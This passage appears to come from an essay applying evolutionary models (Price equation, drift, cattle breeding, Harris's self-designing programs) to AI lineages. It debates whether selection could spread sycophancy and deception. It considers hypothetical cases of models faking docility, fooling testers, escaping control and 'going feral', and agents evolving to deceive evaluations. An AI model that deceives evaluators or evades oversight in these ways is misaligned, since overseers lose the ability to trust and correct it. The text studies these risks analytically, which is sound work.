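Nobody outside the frontier companies can fill in such a table with real numbers, but the open models on Hugging Face give some idea of how much changes between parent and successor. Laufer and colleagues compared models by their metadata (licence, languages, task and so on) and by their developers' documentation.

If each child model changed 15% of its features at random, it would share 85% with its parent, but two siblings would share only about 72% with each other, since each has its own changes. The fine-tuned models in the study, which developers make by training an existing model further, resembled their siblings more than their parents, so people must be changing them in similar directions.

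About 15% of roughly 320,000 child models had a different licence from their parent, and the changes mostly ran from restrictive licences to permissive ones, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. The twenty most common licences could be ranked so that 84% of the changes followed the ranking. Child models also tended to support fewer languages than their parents while keeping English, and their documentation was about half as long. The paper calls these trends "drifts", but unlike genetic drift they have a consistent direction.

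Licences and other metadata are weak evidence of whether a model deceives or flatters. Sibling models may also resemble each other partly because they were made with the same tools, since about 30% of derivative models have documentation labelled as automatically generated. The study still shows that redesign can change thousands of models in the same direction without any of them having to displace another.

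### Selection inside the redesign term

Some of what the Price equation counts as redesign is itself selection. Suppose A's developer trained ten candidates with an average flattery score of 28 and released one that scored 35. If we apply the equation again within the company, changes in training account for 8 points of A's 15-point increase, and the choice of candidate accounts for the other 7. The table that compares companies counts all 15 points as redesign.

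Selection among candidates can be reliable even though each generation has only one parent. Suppose a developer trains a hundred variants, releases the one with the best test score, and builds the next hundred from it. The best of a hundred typically scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If test scores have a 0.3 correlation with flattery, the chosen model will typically be about 0.75 standard deviations more flattering than the average variant.

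If the candidates keep varying as much as they did at the start, flattery will rise by about nine standard deviations, give or take three, over twelve generations. With only five candidates per generation, it will rise by about four, give or take three.

The one-over-Ne rule doesn't prevent this because it compares how fast selection acts with how fast existing variety is lost. Here the developer creates new variety in every generation, so selection can act in the same direction each time.

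The example assumes conditions that favor selection. Nobody trains a hundred frontier models from scratch, so most variants must come from cheaper late stages of training and may differ little in flattery. Staff may also notice the trend and reverse it. But even a modest correlation between a trait and test scores is enough for selection to shift the trait, so the fifth premise fails for traits that affect the scores developers use.

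### Twelve generations of dairy cattle

Cattle breeders have shown on a large scale that selection can be strong even with few parents. The United States has about nine million dairy cows, mostly Holsteins. Artificial insemination allows a single popular bull to father tens of thousands of daughters, so most estimates of the breed's effective population size fall between about 40 and 100.

The average American dairy cow gave about 3,200 kilograms of milk in 1960 and about 10,900 in 2023, according to the US Department of Agriculture. Geneticists usually credit breeding with at least half of the increase, and better feed and care with most of the rest. The increase took about a dozen generations, at roughly five years each.

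Breeders achieved this by testing many young bulls and keeping few. They judged each bull by the milk of dozens of daughters on different farms, which averaged out much of the luck that affects any one cow's yield. Milk yield also depends on thousands of genes with small effects. With an Ne of 50, chance largely determines whether many individual gene variants spread or disappear, but the combined effect of all the variants still moves steadily in the direction breeders choose.

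The geneticist Alan Robertson worked out in 1960 how far such selection can go. The gain in each generation is proportional to the genetic variety that remains, and drift removes a fraction 1/(2Ne) of that variety each time. If the first generation gains R, the later gains shrink by that fraction, and the whole series adds up to

2Ne × R.

With an Ne of 50, breeders could eventually gain up to a hundred times the first generation's improvement, and a dozen generations would achieve only about 11% of that. The hundredfold figure is an upper limit because selection, like chance, uses up variety.

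Drift removes variety twice as fast when each lineage has one parent instead of two, so the limit on the total gain from selection is Ne × R, where R is the first generation's gain. Five AI lineages with no redesign could expect at most five times the first generation's gain, with about half of it coming in the first three generations. This limit is much tighter than the one on cattle, but it applies only to the variety the lineages start with, and AI developers add more whenever they train a new model.

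### How much a bankruptcy can explain

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) used the Price equation to argue that competition alone produces very little evolution. He was responding to a claim that selection pressure requires only limited resources and competing actors that pass on their characteristics, and he asked how much pressure those conditions produce.

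Companies compete, fail and occasionally spin off new companies, but a company's character depends heavily on its leaders, whom it can't copy into its offspring. If companies don't much resemble their ancestors four generations back, selection can't build on changes older than that. DNA is copied faithfully enough that a gene with a 3% advantage can spread over hundreds of generations, and other genes can then come to depend on it.

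Some companies fail because they are badly run, so the surviving ones are better run on average. Yudkowsky compares this with stars. The stars we see are disproportionately ones that didn't explode early, but they don't pass their stability on to new stars. He concludes that people design the complex features of companies, and that bankruptcy adds only a few bits of information to what we see.

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so picking one lineage out of five supplies about 2.3 bits. Even if one lineage replaced all the others in every generation, a dozen generations would supply at most 28 bits, whereas Yudkowsky has in mind features that take hundreds of bits to specify. Picking the best of a hundred candidates supplies up to 6.6 bits per generation, or about 80 over a dozen. A training run that learns from millions of scored answers can gain far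 more information.

Yudkowsky's conditions for strong evolution include high-fidelity inheritance over many generations and the frequent birth of a large part of the population. AI lineages can inherit more faithfully than companies because a developer can copy a model's weights exactly, although a new pretraining run passes on much less. But they go through too few generations, at least if we count only those that competition can act on.

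One commenter on the post replied that selection can have dramatic results without building anything complex. If somebody released self-copying nanorobots with a circuit that stops them from multiplying, and the circuit broke in one robot, that robot's descendants could overrun everything after a single step of selection. Deception in AI could be similar, since training may already have produced it, and selection would then only have to favour it.

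The reply is correct, but it relies on an enormous difference in reproduction, because the intact robots stop multiplying. With only a few AI companies, a one-step change like that needs either a comparably large advantage or luck.

### Breeding and blind selection

If design accounts for most of the change, the outcome depends on what designers want. Boudry and Friederich base their answer to Hendrycks on this point. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that it will therefore produce selfish machines.

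Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. One is the fidelity of copying. Another is how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on accident, and that dependence is doubtful when only five lineages compete. AI also differs from typical biological evolution because developers borrow from one another and redesign systems in large leaps. Boudry and Friederich consider the most important difference to be that intelligent people do the selecting.

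Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that criterion AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release or abandon. Such selection can favour the opposite of selfishness, as when breeders made many dogs docile by killing aggressive ones or not breeding from them.

Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include dog breeding, but then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, which has no selector with aims. They add that domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since people have also bred fighting dogs and could breed lethal military AI.

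Boudry and Friederich respond to the objection that a clever system could work out what its breeders want and fake it. They argue that a system with a motive to fake docility is already selfish, so the objection is circular. They also see no good reason to expect deception to build up gradually over many generations without the designers ever reacting effectively, as it would have to for the process to count as Darwinian. The small number of frontier generations helps their case against gradual build-up between companies, though a test that rewards concealed faults could increase deception much faster inside one company.

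They do agree with Hendrycks about one situation. If AI systems escaped human control and copied themselves without supervision, they would "go feral", and blind selection could then produce the traits he fears. Such a population might have millions of members, in which case the small-numbers argument would not apply.

The dispute continued in 2026, when the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish between breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. Farmers kept control of the cattle they bred for milk, but the three researchers worry that developers will select AI for greater cognitive capacity and that this may erode the developers' control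 over it, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, which announced the paper.

Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence about general systems, because a chess program can't recognise that someone is testing it or influence its developer's decisions, abilities that could make a cleverer system harder to select.

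Müller and his co-authors also objected that many people now copy and modify open models, which looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, done by many people. Farmers all over medieval Europe produced crop varieties without a central plan, and he thinks many breeders with different tastes make it less likely that all AI will converge on one type. At the frontier, however, the few breeders sell to similar customers and use many of the same benchmarks.

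In *Reply to Boudry*, part of a further exchange that summer, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appealed to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full certainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious harm. They also predicted that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour.

Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* accepted the prediction but noted that dog breeders worked the same way for millennia without knowing about genes. The comparison supports breeding as a method, but dog breeders could usually see the trait they wanted. A tester who judges honesty by outward behaviour will keep both honest models and models that hide their faults well.

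Boudry also claims that a deployed language model's propagation does not depend at all on whether the model deceives anyone. The GPT-4o campaign is a partial counterexample, although people campaigned because of the model's warmth rather than any deception.

Rana and Singh (2026) point out in a letter to the same journal, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone says how to measure it. They propose assessing whether an AI agent and the system around it can evolve, as well as what the model can do.

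### Customers who breed without meaning to

Breeders often serve someone else's aims. Dairy farmers selected for yield because buyers paid for milk, and cows' fertility fell for decades as an unwanted side effect. American breeding evaluations added a measure of fertility in 2003, and the trend then improved.

Darwin called a related process unconscious selection, in which people who keep their best animals change a breed over time, whether or not they intend to. Boudry and Friederich place this between deliberate breeding and blind natural selection, and it fits AI companies well. A company that keeps whichever model version retains the most subscribers will select for flattery if flattery helps retain them, even if nobody there ever mentions it.

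Boudry himself describes current AI systems as obedient and helpful to the point of being annoyingly sycophantic. He agrees that people may breed systems to hold users' attention, which he compares to tobacco companies making cigarettes addictive, but he argues that we should blame the profit motive rather than blind evolution. That is fair as a matter of definition, but a prediction that models will flatter people more doesn't depend on what we call the cause.

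Rivals influence the breeder too, and Hendrycks expects competitive pressure to erode safety. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite commercial and national competition. Airlines that neglected safety lost customers, and the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, which exposed security failures at Pan Am, contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

Boudry and Friederich's comparison of AI with planes and reactors supports their optimism mainly for faults that customers or regulators can see. Passengers notice plane crashes, and regulators can list the main ways in which a reactor fails. But users often enjoy flattery, and people who are successfully deceived don't know it. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has a wider range of uses and is harder to understand, but they don't think these differences favour selfishness.

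This pressure doesn't depend on the number of lineages. If five developers sell to similar customers, each can breed its models towards the same trait, and the trait can become universal without any company failing. Chance differences in which companies succeed can't easily cancel a pressure that acts on all of them. To predict the result, we would need to know what customers reward and what developers measure, and the one-over-Ne rule doesn't include either.

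### AI systems that design their successors

Harris's model is the clearest theoretical case against relying on breeders. Its programs design their own successors, but people still set each program's fitness by allocating computing power, so the population is domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's terms.

No lineage returns to an earlier design, so a bad choice can commit it to decline. A program that scores well may still design poor successors. Suppose program X has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have a fitness of 0.9, while program Y has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.1. X's lineage is twice as large after one generation, but Y's overtakes it in the fifth and is more than four times as large after twelve.

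Harris measures this long-run growth with a lineage exponent, the average growth factor per generation far into the future. The average is a geometric mean because growth multiplies. The exponent is 0.9 for X and 1.1 for Y. A descendant's exponent can't exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes the descendant's. Over generations, any branch whose exponent falls below the original program's shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

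The locked copies in Harris's model guard against steady decline because their offspring always have the same fitness as they do. AI companies could do something similar by keeping old models and returning to them when a new design disappoints.

Harris adds usefulness and deception into one fitness score and finds that evolution selects for both. This result holds only if the same program can approach the maximum of each. Otherwise an honest program can win, as when it has a usefulness of 10 and the most deceptive program scores 7 for usefulness and 2 for deception. Harris suggests allocating computing power by automated tests instead of human judgement, which would remove the reward for fooling people, though he notes that programs could still exploit flaws in the tests.

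For domestication, this means that a breeder who controls all reproduction can still spread deception if it gains programs computing power, even when no program has a prior motive to deceive. The model's omissions listed by Harris include communication between AI systems, strategic behaviour and the merging of code from different lineages.

The theorems don't give the speed of these changes, but a simple case does. Suppose two locked programs start with equal shares, and one has 90% of the other's fitness. Its weight relative to the other falls by a tenth each generation, so after twelve generations it has 28% of the other's weight, and its share of the two has fallen from 50% to 22%. A program with 99% of the other's fitness would keep 89% of its relative weight over the same period.

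Locked copies may also start out rare. If the best program's locked copies begin with 1% of the computing power and their rivals are 90% as fit, the copies hold only about 3.5% after twelve generations. The model leaves out chance, which could easily eliminate so small a share when there are only a handful of lineages.

The same calculation gives a very different result for agents competing inside one company. A developer could divide its computing power among thousands of agents and create a new generation several times a day. Chance would matter much less in a population of that size, and after a thousand generations a variant 99% as fit as the best would fall to about 0.004% of its starting abundance relative to the best. Any trait the developer's evaluations rewarded, including success in fooling them, could spread through the agents within a year.
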